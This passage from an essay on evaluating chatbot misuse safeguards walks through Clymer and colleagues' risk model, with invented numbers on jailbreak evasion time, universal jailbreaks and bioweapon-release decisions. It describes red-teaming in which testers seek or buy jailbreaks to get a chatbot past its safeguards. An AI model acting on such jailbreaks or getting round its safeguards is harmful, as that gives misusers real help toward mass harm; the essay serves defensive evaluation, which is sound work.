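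| Success against time with an unprotected chatbot | Experts, using tests of what the chatbot can do |
| Useful requests per hour | Experts, using the same tests |
| Success against time with no chatbot | Expert judgement |
| How long misusers will keep trying | Expert judgement |
| Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| Harm from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |

To measure evasion time, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer pays red-teamers to get the chatbot to answer them. Red-teamers may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as real misusers could. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected chatbot would give. Constant bans would interrupt the test, so the developer adds a time penalty for each ban a red-teamer would have received. A separate team estimates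 the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

The model does not require an estimate of what an attack is worth to the attacker, which is one of the hardest inputs to estimate in deterrence models. It assumes that misusers have a certain amount of time and use it. This assumption fits a person set on mass killing better than it fits a fraudster. But the model also fixes the number of attempts, so it cannot show whether safeguards deter people from trying or whether a chatbot with weak safeguards attracts them.

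Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false, although a developer can choose conservative versions of each. One assumption is that misusers send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Taken literally, this can make a safeguarded chatbot look safer than no chatbot, because misusers keep wasting time on evading safeguards when they would do better without the chatbot. A misuser who plays a best response would give up on the chatbot at that point, so the added risk can fall to zero but should not go below it.

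### An example in hours

All the numbers in this example are invented. A misuser has 200 hours. With an unprotected chatbot, their chance of success after *t* hours of work is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/2000), or about 9.5% if they work for all 200 hours. If evading the safeguards takes 80 hours, only 120 remain for the work and the chance falls to about 5.8%.

If the same work takes four times as long without a chatbot, 200 hours give about a 2.5% chance of success. The unprotected chatbot then adds 7.0 percentage points and the safeguarded one adds 3.4, so the safeguards remove about half of the added risk.

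If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes one hour to use, each misuser has 199 hours left and the chance returns to about 9.5% for all of them at once. The red team's average evasion time before publication would not predict this, because the next misuser does not have to repeat the search.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the developer responds. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps red-teaming after release and has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access when the estimated risk approaches the limit. One month is fast enough in their simulation, because attempts are slow and the risk therefore takes three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appears.

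The hours example gives a similar result if the misuser works 20 hours a week. During the first four weeks, the misuser can use the jailbreak and has 79 hours for useful work. The developer then blocks it, and the misuser spends 80 of the remaining 120 hours finding another way in. In total, the misuser has 119 useful hours and a 5.8% chance of success, almost the same as if nobody had published anything.

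But this assumes the misuser needs the chatbot throughout the project. Someone who could collect all the necessary answers in the first week would still have them after the repair, so the chance would stay at about 9.5%. Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that extra requests on any one day bring little benefit, and acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can do great harm. Their simulation also assumes a published jailbreak does not lead to more attempts. A developer relying on a one-month deadline should check both assumptions first.

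### Testing a conclusion before relying on it

A developer can use a model like this without believing its exact output. The aim is to find out whether the decision would be the same under every assumption that a reasonable person might make:

1. State the conclusion, including the number that would change the decision, before doing the calculation.
2. Vary each assumption over its plausible range, first alone and then together with others.
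3. Check whether the decision changes, and at what value.
4. Measure the input that matters most, or change the plan so that it matters less.
5. Set a date for reviewing the decision, and list the events that would bring the review forward.

Suppose the developer in the hours example has to decide whether to offer its chatbot's advanced biology features to everyone or only to vetted researchers. It will open them to everyone if this adds fewer than 50 expected deaths a year. It estimates that there will be one serious attempt every ten years and that a success would kill 10,000 people, so each percentage point added to an attempt's chance of success adds 10 expected deaths a year. The safeguarded chatbot adds about 34 expected deaths a year, so on the first calculation the developer would open the features to everyone.

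The developer then varies one input at a time. These ranges are also invented, and real ones could be much wider:

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Added deaths a year | Decision changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 10 to 101 | 0.15 |
| Deaths from a success | 10,000 | 3,000 to 30,000 | 10 to 101 | 14,900 |
| Hours a misuser will spend | 200 | 100 to 400 | 0 to 99 | 248 |
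| Hours needed for evasion | 80 | 40 to 120 | 52 to 15 | 45 |
| How many times faster the chatbot makes the work | 4 | 2 to 10 | 9 to 48 | 12 |

Only the last input leaves the decision unchanged across its whole range. Small errors can also combine to change the decision. Raising attempts to 0.14 a year gives 47 deaths, and cutting evasion time to 50 hours gives 48, so either error alone would still allow release. Both together give 67, which would not. The estimate of 34 is therefore not a good enough reason to open the features.

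More research will not settle the number of attempts or the deaths from a success any time soon. But Clymer and colleagues point out that the answer is easy when evading the safeguards takes longer than the time the chatbot saves, so the developer can make both numbers irrelevant by making evasion slow enough. A misuser with 400 hours could do the same work in 100 with an unprotected chatbot, saving 300. If evasion took more than 300 hours, the chatbot would be no use to anyone in the developer's range.

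The persistence of misusers then becomes the most important input, and an average is not enough to describe it. Suppose nine in ten misusers would give up after 50 hours and the tenth would spend 1,550. The average is still 200 hours, and if evasion takes 80 hours, the chatbot still adds about 34 deaths a year. But raising evasion time to 300 hours would now reduce the added deaths only to 29 a year, because nearly all the risk comes from the most persistent tenth. Court records and investigations of past plots could show how long such people kept trying, although they would be less informative about plots that nobody discovered.

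The developer also needs to know how long a novice would take to evade the safeguards. Paying novices to try to get harmless stand-in requests past them would give a better estimate than multiplying expert red-teamers' hours by a guessed factor. The test should allow published jailbreaks, which could reduce the time to an hour.

On this evidence, the developer should restrict the features to vetted researchers for now. It could review the decision after three months, or sooner if someone published a universal jailbreak or red-teamers got in much faster than before. A universal jailbreak would raise the estimate for open access from 34 to 70 deaths a year, which is over the limit even if every other input stays at its best estimate.

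The release of an equally capable open-weight model should also trigger a review, for the opposite reason. Misusers could then get similar help elsewhere, so the restriction would prevent less harm while still inconveniencing honest researchers. The limit of 50 deaths doesn't account for the benefits of giving those researchers wider access, such as faster work on vaccines. A developer that didn't consider those benefits when setting its limit would have to do so in the review.

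### Whether to wait for a validated model

An obvious objection to this caution is that nobody can decide without a model. A manager who refuses to calculate still has beliefs about who will attack and how hard they will try, and those beliefs are harder to criticise because nobody has written them down. Collins and colleagues make a similar case for game theory in cybersecurity, where they think ad hoc decisions are too risky because mistakes are so damaging. Clymer and colleagues call their method a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, but believe an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

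Waiting is also a choice. A developer that delays a release until someone validates a model of bioterrorism is assuming that the delay does less harm than the release would, and validation may never come. Writing down the assumptions lets other people find the weak ones. In the hours example, writing them down showed that the decision depended on a few very persistent people, which a manager relying on intuition could easily have missed.

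But a written model can distract people from whatever it leaves out. Rubinstein asked students how many of a company's 196 workers it should keep during a recession. Some saw a table of profits at different staffing levels, and others saw a formula that gave almost the same profits. Profit was highest at 100 workers in both versions. About 75% of the mathematics, economics and business students who saw the formula chose 100, compared with only 16% of the mathematics students who saw the table.

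Many of those who chose 100 also thought that a real manager would dismiss fewer people. They had noticed the conflict between profits and jobs but answered as if they were solving an exercise. A board that sees only "34 expected deaths, limit 50" may make the same mistake. The board should first see the table of ranges and a list of what the model leaves out.

Making every input pessimistic does not safely solve the problem. If five inputs multiply together and a developer doubles each of them, the result is 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. After several false alarms, a developer may ignore the next one.

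A developer should demand more validation of a game model when it cannot reverse the decision the model informs. If the developer hosts its AI system, it can open a feature based on a rough estimate, watch for trouble and withdraw it within days, provided that a few days of access could not be catastrophic. It cannot recall published weights, so a decision to publish them should be justified across the full plausible range of every input that matters.
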